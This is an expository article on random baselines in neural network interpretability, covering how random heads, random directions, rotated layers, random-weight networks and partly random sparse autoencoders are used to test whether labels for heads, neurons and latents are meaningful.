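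Shuffling the pairs would detect such cases. A head that scored as well on France–Santiago and Chile–Paris as on the true pairs would be promoting capitals in general rather than mapping each country to its own capital. One could also set a separate threshold for each relation, based on the scores of random heads, instead of using 15% for all.

The random matrices differ from real heads in an important property, their rank. The 1,600-by-1,600 matrix W of a GPT-2 XL head has rank 64, like the weight matrices of CLIP's heads, while a matrix of independent random entries almost certainly has full rank. The product of a random 1,600-by-64 matrix and a random 64-by-1,600 matrix would have been a closer match. It is hard to predict whether more random heads would then have passed.

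MAPS can also label heads without a list of relations. It selects the 30 tokens whose embeddings W lengthens most in proportion to their original length, which avoids favouring long embeddings, and shows GPT-4o each token with its five highest-scoring targets. GPT-4o reported a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, though it was allowed to answer that there was none. In a human study, it was right about whether a pattern was present 80% of the time. But the researchers tested the random matrices only for known relations, so there is no chance level to compare with the 62%. The human study does not provide one, because people may also agree that a list from a random head has a pattern.

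### Removing heads to test their labels

Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the model relies on the heads they had labelled. They removed up to 150 of the heads that scored highest for a relation and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of other heads chosen at random, averaged over five runs. They also tested the model on tasks that depend on different relations. The table shows accuracy for Pythia 12B.

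| Relation | Intact model | Labelled heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing labelled heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Noun to pronoun | 88% | 46% | 86% | 90%, 88% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

The result for capitals is about as clear as this kind of test can give. The heads for comparatives also matter, but removing them lowered accuracy on other tasks by 29 points, so "comparatives" describes only part of what they do, which the random-head control alone would not have shown.

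In that control, the labelled heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. If heads in some layers matter more for every task, part of the difference could be due to the layer rather than the label. *Head Pursuit* (Basile et al.) avoids this problem by using ten random sets of heads matched by layer.

Basile and colleagues label a head from its outputs on many prompts, not from its weights. They use matching pursuit, the method that TextSpan modifies, with the vocabulary as the pool. Each round picks the token w with the largest total |e_w·r₁| + |e_w·r₂| + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the parts of the head's outputs that earlier tokens leave unexplained. For one head in Mistral-7B, the first five tokens were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", and the researchers labelled it "Politics". For the same head, projecting each output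 onto the vocabulary separately and taking the most frequent top tokens gave "vaccine", "Covid", "pandemic", "COVID" and "Soviet", which most readers would label as the pandemic. At least one of these labels is incomplete, but we can't tell which from the two lists.

To find heads for a chosen topic, they restrict the vocabulary to a list of words and rank the heads by how much of their output variance those words explain. In the toxicity experiment, they reversed the sign of the chosen heads' outputs and tested the model on two sets of prompts. RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) comes from web text, while researchers wrote Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) to provoke harmful answers. The table gives the number of toxic responses as a percentage of the unmodified model's, with the range of the middle half of the ten random sets in brackets.

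| Prompts | Heads reversed | Matching pursuit | Vocabulary projection | Random heads, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 83% | 91% | 102% (94–113%) |
| RTP | 16 | 67% | 79% | 100% (89–105%) |
| RTP | 32 | 66% | 71% | 113% (100–122%) |
| TET | 8 | 83% | 81% | 97% (92–98%) |
| TET | 16 | 68% | 73% | 95% (90–100%) |
| TET | 32 | 49% | 68% | 95% (91–98%) |

The chosen heads had a larger effect than the typical random set in every row. With only ten random sets, the chosen heads would beat all of them by chance one time in 11, so the consistency across rows and the size of the gaps matter more than any single comparison. But the rows are not independent, since the 32 heads include the top 8 and 16.

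Reversing 32 random heads raised the median number of toxic responses on RTP by 13%, so comparing the chosen heads only with the unmodified model would understate their effect. The results also depend on how toxicity is measured. The table uses a classifier, but Basile and colleagues also counted toxic words left out of the list used to select the heads. Reversing 8 chosen heads left the frequency of these words on RTP unchanged, even though the classifier flagged 17% fewer responses. Reversing 32 chosen heads reduced it to 72% of its original level on RTP and 56% on TET, compared with 121% and 102% for random heads.

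Fewer toxic responses could also mean that the model's text had become garbled. Basile and colleagues' experiments with image captions address this concern. In LLaVA-NeXT, which combines Mistral with an image encoder, reversing 16 heads chosen with colour words cut colour words in captions to 18% of the original number, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91%. Reversing random sets of heads left colour words at 115% and quality at 99%. Each model needs its own random baseline, because random heads did far more damage in Gemma3-12B, where reversing 32 of them reduced median accuracy on traffic signs to 41% of the original.

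Choosing heads with a different word list tests whether the words on the list matter. The random sets don't test this, because they replace the heads and keep the topic. Basile and colleagues ran this test for image classification by selecting heads with the class names of one dataset and measuring accuracy on another. Accuracy fell most when the datasets were related, such as one of handwritten digits and one of photographed digits. With heads chosen for digits, accuracy also fell on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. This fits the digit label better than a general role in classifying images, since accuracy would then have fallen just as much on unrelated datasets.

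## Random directions compared with a network's own neurons

A random vector can also be used in place of a neuron to rank inputs. Many text labels are based on the images or sentences that activate a neuron most strongly. If the top inputs along a random direction have as much in common as the neuron's top inputs, the theme shared by the neuron's inputs is weak evidence about that neuron. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether top inputs along random directions do have as much in common.

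### Top images along a random direction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared random directions with individual neurons in image classifiers. Let φ(x) be the vector of activations that a layer computes for image x. The activation of neuron i is φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere. Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by finding the held-out images with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ. For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues found the images with the largest φ(x)·v, where v is a random vector, so that φ(x)·v is a randomly weighted sum of the activations of all the layer's neurons.

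Szegedy and colleagues studied a network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The images that scored highest along a random direction shared features such as a "lower left loop", much as the images that most activated a single neuron did. AlexNet, a photograph classifier, gave similar results. They concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

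They judged the images by eye, without a score or a count. The experiment therefore shows that random directions can produce coherent lists, but not how often they do. The descriptions were also loose, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for one neuron and "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke" for one random direction.

### Rotating a whole layer

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a count instead of inspection. They used Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its activation is a map. They scored this map in five steps.

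1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the activation is above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compute the overlap between the marked regions and the regions labelled with the concept.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest overlap, provided it exceeds 0.04.
5. Count the distinct concepts in the layer.

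They applied this to a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They then drew a random rotation Q, by filling a 256-by-256 matrix with independent draws from a normal distribution and making its rows perpendicular and of length 1, and scored Qφ(x) in place of φ(x). The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. If most directions corresponded to some concept, it would have matched about as many, though different ones.

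Rotation is a fair baseline because it changes only the axes. For any two activation vectors a and b, (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b, so all lengths, distances and angles stay the same. Multiplying by Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so the rest of the network can still make exactly the same predictions. The rotated layer also has 256 perpendicular axes, so it gets as many chances to match a concept as the original. Each new axis is a random direction like the ones Szegedy and colleagues used. Its largest weight on any of the 256 original units is usually only about 0.19.

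Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and the count dropped in both. When they retrained the layers above a rotated layer from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without rotating, so a network can learn the task about equally well from either set of axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) likewise concludes that the choice of axes matters but that no single set is necessary for accuracy.

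Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations. A rotation Q in 256 dimensions turns 128 perpendicular planes, each by its own angle, and the partial rotation Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of that angle. For a random Q, the angles are spread roughly evenly between −180° and 180°. The cosine between a neuron's axis and its partly rotated version is then about sin(πα)/(πα), which is 0.90 for α = 0.25, 0.64 for α = 0.5 and 0 for α = 1. They found fewer concepts the further they rotated, as one would expect if the number of concepts depends on closeness to the neurons' axes.

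### Why looking and counting disagree

The two results are compatible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons, which is consistent with both results. It gives no rates, and its examples of random directions were hand-picked.

Looking only at top images can also hide a real difference between a mixture and a single neuron. Suppose one neuron fires only on four images of dogs, with activations 10, 9, 8 and 7, and another fires only on four images of lamps, with activations 9, 8, 7 and 6. A mixture with weight 0.8 on the dog neuron and 0.6 on the lamp neuron has activations of 8.0, 7.2, 6.4 and 5.6 on the dogs and 5.4, 4.8, 4.2 and 3.6 on the lamps. Its top four images are all dogs, just like the dog neuron's. But it fires on all eight images, so its overlap with "dog" is 0.5, while the dog neuron's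 is 1. Zhou and colleagues found such a mixture among their rotated units. Its top images consistently showed heads, but its overlap with "head" across the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

Counting concepts has weaknesses too. Because of the cut-off, a small change in overlap can change the count a lot. If every unit's overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, the count would fall to zero. The count also falls if several units match the same concept, even if each match is good. So "80% fewer concepts" doesn't mean that the average rotated unit is 80% less interpretable.

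The fixed list of concepts is another limitation. In the AlexNet layer, raters found a valid human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. People can evidently describe some units that the listed concepts fit badly, and the same may be true of rotated units. The raters judged only the original units, so there is no human count to compare with the 80%.

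### The role of the activation function

Elhage and colleagues call a network's axes privileged if something in the architecture, such as an activation function applied to each neuron separately, makes concepts more likely to line up with them. Even then, concepts often don't line up with the axes.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made the idea precise. For an activation function σ, they asked which invertible matrices A have a counterpart B such that

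σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

If such a B exists, the next layer can undo the effect of applying A before the activation function. With no activation function, every invertible A qualifies, so no axes are special. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, only matrices that reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors qualify.

A 45° rotation in two dimensions shows why others fail. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). If we rotate first, the two vectors become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), and ReLU turns them into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No matrix B can map (1, 0) to both of these outputs.

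The theory predicts that rotation will reduce the number of interpretable units only where there is an activation function. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with Network Dissection on three image classifiers.

| Network | Activation function on the layer's output | Interpretable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified | None | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

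The two networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, which left less room for a drop, but that can't explain the increase in ConvNeXt. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) adds a different kind of evidence by moving the special directions instead of removing them. When the activation function favoured a different set of directions, the activations clustered around those rather than the usual axes.

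ReLU may also make the rotation test easy for neurons to pass. A neuron with ReLU outputs 0 whenever its input is negative, so it can output 0 on most images, while a random mixture of 256 such neurons rarely does. Part of the neurons' advantage could come from firing on few images, regardless of which images those are. Rotating the neurons in pairs would preserve more of this selectivity and make the baseline harder to beat.

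In a transformer, the feed-forward neurons have an activation function, but the running representation does not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times fewer units with the neurons' activations than with the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs. They suggest that the activation function is the reason. A layer's output also has fewer coordinates than the layer has neurons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation.

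### One BERT neuron, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers and called each coordinate a neuron. These are coordinates of the running representation, not feed-forward neurons, so the argument from activation functions gives no reason to expect them to be special.

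Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they were about characters taking out an object. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have found a clear label for the neuron, but a different corpus would have contradicted it. Across four corpora, the neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

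To see how much of this was specific to neurons, the researchers mixed together three kinds of ten-sentence lists: top sentences for a neuron, top sentences for a random direction, and random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each list. They knew which corpus the list came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
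|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the illusion is "equally pervasive among neurons and random directions". The table shows only that random directions produce patterns about as often as neurons do. The figure of 2.5 patterns is for neurons only, so it doesn't show whether the patterns of random directions change as much from corpus to corpus. The samples are also too small to rule out a true difference of about 20 percentage points either way.

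### A small advantage in recent language models

A more sensitive test does find a difference. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues applied full and partial rotations to the running representations of 12 language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. They matched each unit of a target, such as another language model, with the coordinate that correlated best with it on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) had already used partial rotation to show that the neuron axes of separately trained image networks match better than chance.

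| Target | Average correlation, random rotation | Average correlation, model's own axes |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Brain responses of people reading, first experiment | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Brain responses of people reading, second experiment | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The differences are small but consistent. In both brain experiments, all 12 models did better with their own axes than with random ones, as did all 12 pairs of language models. The models' own axes also matched linguistic properties better on average, by amounts ranging from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's meaning through each sense. 25 lists of sentences are too few to reveal an advantage this small, so these results don't conflict with those for BERT.

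De Varda and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end. So the advantage is mostly learned, even though these coordinates have no activation function. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

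Directions found from data can do better than a model's own axes, even when those axes beat random ones. De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to maximise the match, and on held-out data it beat the models' own axes for every model and target, usually by a wide margin. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found directions in an image classifier by grouping similar activations. The top five images for these directions resembled each other more than those for single neurons did, though the grouping builds in some of that resemblance. For language models, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that randomly chosen SAE latents were significantly more interpretable on average than randomly chosen feed-forward neurons.

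### What a random direction inherits

A random direction can produce a coherent list because the activations still come from a trained network and real text. Similar sentences tend to have similar activations, just as related words have similar embeddings.

Suppose a corpus forms 100 clusters of 1,000 sentences each, and that positions along a random direction are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the cluster centres and 0.3 for the sentences within each cluster. The highest centre is then at about 2.5 and the next at about 2.15. The tenth-highest sentence in the highest cluster is at about 3.2, above the highest sentence in the next cluster, which is at about 3.1. Most of the top ten sentences therefore typically come from one cluster and share a topic, even though the direction has no meaning of its own. A different corpus has different clusters, so its top sentences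 along the same direction share a different topic.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. A simple classifier could identify which of the four corpora a sentence came from using only the sentence's vector, so the corpora occupy different regions of the space. When annotators had found a pattern in a neuron's top sentences, those sentences tended to be about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the full space, but this was much less true when annotators had found no pattern.

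Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in 56 of the 768 lists. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of questions.

Random directions are a null baseline for testing whether neurons are better axes than others. In the BERT experiment, the similar rates for neurons (80%) and random directions (82%) give no sign that they are. These rates don't suggest that the activations are meaningless, since random sentences had a pattern only 14% of the time. The gap between 82% and 14% doesn't show that training created the meaning, which only a comparison with random weights could test.

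Some neurons' activations do track the frequency of particular words across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance this would happen in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases in a single corpus, and in fewer than one in ten million in all four. They found this pattern in 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in single corpora and 1.9% in all four. Common words such as "can", "is" and "are" showed it most often, so some of these neurons may respond to little more than sentence length. The researchers didn't repeat the count for random directions, so their results don't show whether the pattern is more common for neurons.

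## Random baselines for labels written by a language model

Two annotators could read the 87 lists of sentences in the BERT experiment, but this isn't feasible for the 307,200 neurons that GPT-4 labelled or the millions of latents in a large set of SAEs. Researchers therefore use language models to write and score the labels. These scores also need baselines, because a fluent label may lead to some correct predictions for almost any component.

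### How a label gets its score

OpenAI's original score, now called the simulation score, is the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper scores in which the judging model only gives yes-or-no answers. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

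| Score | What the judging model does with the label | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | Correlation of 0 |
| Detection | Reads whole excerpts and picks those on which the component fires | Half right, if it fires on half of them |
| Fuzzing | Reads excerpts with some tokens marked and picks those where the component fires on the marked tokens | Half right, if half are marked correctly |

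Suppose the label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". For detection, the judge should accept an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. For fuzzing, it should reject a sentence about offensive line coaches if the marked word is "about". Some studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead of the share of correct answers. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is again 0.5.

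When people rated 81 labels against excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But fuzzing has a weakness that matters for random networks. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right tokens can get a high fuzzing score even if it ignores their context.

Labels that are too broad can also do well on all these scores. EleutherAI, which developed detection and fuzzing, warns that such methods favour recall and that counterexamples picked at random are a weak test of precision. Suppose a latent fires only on "tight end", which occurs in one excerpt in 10,000, and its label is "American football", which fits one excerpt in 50. In a detection test with equal numbers of firing and other excerpts, the judge accepts all the firing ones and wrongly accepts 2% of the others, for 99% accuracy.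 But across the corpus, the latent fires on only one in 200 of the excerpts that fit the label.

### Labels paired with the wrong neurons

The simplest null baseline for a written label is to test it on a different neuron. The label is just as fluent and specific, but it has no connection with the neuron being tested.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applies this baseline to 300 labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those strings fit the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired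 (recall). The F1-score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers tested the same labels on random neurons.

An F1-score of 0.56 is poor for labels that scored so well on OpenAI's test. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, the F1-score correlated at −0.1 with the simulation score. The correlation would probably be weak anyway, because all the simulation scores lie between 0.8 and 1. But the researchers also point out that OpenAI's mix of top and random excerpts, with only five random ones per label, rarely shows that a label is too broad.

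The baseline of 0.00 is also very easy to beat. A random neuron hardly ever fires on the few words that a specific label names, so a label with an F1-score of 0.1 would pass. The "American football" label would pass too, since it would be right only about half the time on an unrelated latent, compared with 99% on its own. A harder baseline would test each label on neurons with similar labels, to show whether it fits its own neuron better than it fits those.

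The researchers also tested whether groups of neurons represent a label together. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from the activations of N neurons whether a string fits the label. They did this for the N neurons whose own labels were closest in meaning to the tested label and, as a baseline, for N random neurons.

| Prediction from | F1, neurons with matching labels | F1, random neurons |
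|---|---|---|
| One neuron, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| One neuron, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Two neurons, with probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Four neurons, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Sixteen neurons, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The gap shrinks from 0.56 to 0.04 as the predictor gets more freedom, so the small final gap doesn't show that the labels of single neurons are barely better than random ones. The first row tests the label as written, while the last tests whether a trained classifier can find the concept somewhere in sixteen neurons. Probes also have their own chance level, which is why the score for one random neuron rises from 0.00 to 0.29. If half the test strings fit the label, a probe that always answers yes has an F1-score of 0.67 without using the neurons, so the 0.69 for sixteen random neurons may have little to do with what those neurons represent.

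For image models, *CoSy* (2024) uses an image generator to make pictures from the label. The score is the probability that a random one of these pictures activates the neuron more than a random ordinary photograph does. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues checked this score on the output neurons of ImageNet classifiers, whose correct labels are known. In ResNet18, correct class names scored 0.98 on average, and random class names scored 0.47. In DenseNet161, the figures were 0.99 and 0.44.

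The score can separate right labels from wrong ones in the easiest case, but a hidden neuron's label with a score of 0.8 could still be wrong. The scores of random labels in ResNet18 had a standard deviation of 0.21. If they were normally distributed, about one in 17 would exceed 0.8.

### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested whether a network has learned the concepts it appears to represent, which can't be determined by assigning labels to the wrong neurons. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with three random versions and a control.

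| Version | What is random | What each token's embedding is |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but the same every time the token occurs |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except the embeddings | As learned in training |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Random, but the same every time |
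| Control | Only the inputs; the weights are the trained ones | New random noise at every occurrence |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 latents sampled from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Results were similar for detection, and for SAEs trained on ten times as much text for two of the smaller models.

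The control kept the trained weights but had no stable token embeddings, and it scored near chance. A random network with stable embeddings scored about as well as an intact trained one. High scores in this experiment therefore depended mainly on whether a latent's activation could reflect the identity of the current token, and much less on what the network had learned.

The scores also did not reflect some large differences between SAEs. In the one-billion-parameter model, much smaller SAEs with fewer active latents reconstructed the activations clearly less well, but their labels scored about the same. Scores did fall for SAEs trained on only a million tokens, especially in later layers, so they can be used to identify an SAE that has learned very little.

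Two earlier comparisons came out differently. As Heap and colleagues note, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well. This partly fits the Pythia results, where the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low and the gap narrowed with size. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. An SAE on a random chess model has less to find in the input, because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, whereas individual words already carry much of a text's meaning.

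### Token entropy

Since a latent that responds to one word is easy to label, Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They took the excerpts on which a latent fires most strongly and computed the share p_w of its total activation that falls on each token w. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p_w log₂ p_w,

which is 0 bits if the latent fires on a single token, 1 bit if its activation is split evenly between two, and 4 bits if it is spread evenly over sixteen.

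Entropy distinguished the versions, although fuzzing did not. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it stayed low. It was high in every layer of the control, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract concept. Trained models differed from the other versions in having a group of latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents fired on many different tokens, and their labels still predicted which ones. In random models, labels were generally worse for latents that fired on more tokens.

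Examples from a random sample of latents in the 6.9-billion-parameter model illustrate the difference.

| Network | Tokens in the top excerpts | Label (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 8 | "Development" and "Authority", in phrases like "Economic Development Authority" | economic concepts, development and business |
| Step 0, layer 4 | "papers" | the word "papers" |
| Step 0, layer 12 | "trainers" | people who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
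| Re-randomised with embeddings, layer 20 | "Stark" | individuals or entities with authority over something |

The "trainers" latent fires on tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes, so it responds to the word rather than any of its meanings. The "Stark" latent fires on Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its label is a spurious match, since these excerpts have only the string "Stark" in common. Labels for trained models can also be vague. The label of one latent in layer 12 is a long list of punctuation and grammatical elements, although two of its top excerpts contain computer code.

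### Uninformative scores or real structure

The overlap could mean that auto-interpretability scores are uninformative, or the scores could be right about both trained and random networks, because random networks preserve real structure in the text.

A short calculation supports the second view. Suppose each input vector x is a sum of a few concept directions plus noise, x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

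Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can look for them in the output as it could in the input. In a language model, z could just record which token is present. Heap and colleagues use small artificial examples to illustrate that similar sparse structure can survive a random network with non-linear layers.

Their experiments also suggest that random networks can create apparent structure of their own. They passed structured data and plain Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the results. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the structured data than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, because even the noise could be reconstructed with few active latents. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in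 language models.

The control helps to decide this for the labels, but not for reconstruction. A judge sees only the text, so a label can't predict activations that come from structure in random noise. The high scores for random networks must therefore come from the text. They are evidence about whether words can predict when a latent fires, but not about whether training produced it.

Labels in a random network can still be inaccurate. A judge who reads that a latent fires on "individuals or entities" with authority may well accept "Stark" because it looks like a name, and reject commas and verbs. The fuzzing score would then be high even though the label is wrong. A sentence naming another powerful person would expose the error, but random counterexamples rarely include one.

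A token-only baseline would separate a learned concept from a repeated word more directly. It would predict each latent's activations from the current token alone, and a written label's score would count only its improvement over those predictions. OpenAI's researchers compared labels with token baselines in their original study of GPT-2, which helped them find less trivial neurons, such as ones for similes.

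### Dictionaries with random parts

Randomising the weights tests the network under study. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network, randomised parts of the SAE, and trained three kinds of restricted SAE. Each SAE latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction.

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns when each latent should fire.
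- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 latents per SAE, then used each label to classify 100 excerpts, 50 of which made the latent fire. The paper's summary gives an average accuracy of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The 0.87 appears to describe the soft-frozen baseline, for which the detailed results give 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

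Luck still doesn't explain those 30%. A judge who guessed on 100 excerpts would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so an accuracy of 0.7 is four standard deviations above chance. As in the experiment with random directions in BERT, some random directions pick out inputs with a theme. The test is harder here because the label must also cover excerpts on which the latent fires only weakly.

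Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on other tasks. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs its input. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it classifies texts. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The table gives results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, with each baseline drawn in whichever way worked best.

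| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE on both. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure.

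Guessing gives a probing score of 0.50. The editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that. In layer 19, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, and the strictly frozen ones scored 0.49. Since all the SAEs there did about as well as an edit with no effect, their similar scores don't show that random directions edit as well as learned ones.

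Across three layers in two language models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so some of the other differences may be real but too small to detect. The results support the claim that SAEs with random parts can achieve much of the usual performance, but "match" is too strong a word for the strictly frozen versions.

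Another reason to separate the baselines is that a text label describes when a latent fires. This depends on the encoder, which can still learn in both decoder baselines. A latent with a completely random decoder direction could still learn to fire on deadlines, and "deadlines" would then be a correct label. Only the frozen-encoder baseline randomises when a latent fires, and its labels scored much worse.

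### Whether a cosine of 0.8 is still random

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a direction perpendicular to r that the SAE can learn freely. If a concept's direction is perpendicular to r, as it nearly is for a random r in 2,304 dimensions, the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only 0.09. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore align with a concept's direction far more closely than random directions would, although it can't match it exactly.

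Korznikov and colleagues tested stricter limits on the same type of SAE. The last row is for the frozen decoder with the same isotropic starting values.

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular concept | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
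| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 reduced explained variance by 0.09, and freezing the directions completely reduced it by another 0.26. Editing performance also fell most when the directions were frozen. The small freedom that remains at 0.95 therefore matters a lot for explained variance and editing, but it made no clear difference in probing. One possible reason for the large effect is that the SAE adds up about 160 active latents at a time. If all 160 were equally active and each had a learned part of length 0.31 in the same direction, these parts would add up to about 50, while the random parts would largely cancel and leave a vector of length 12.

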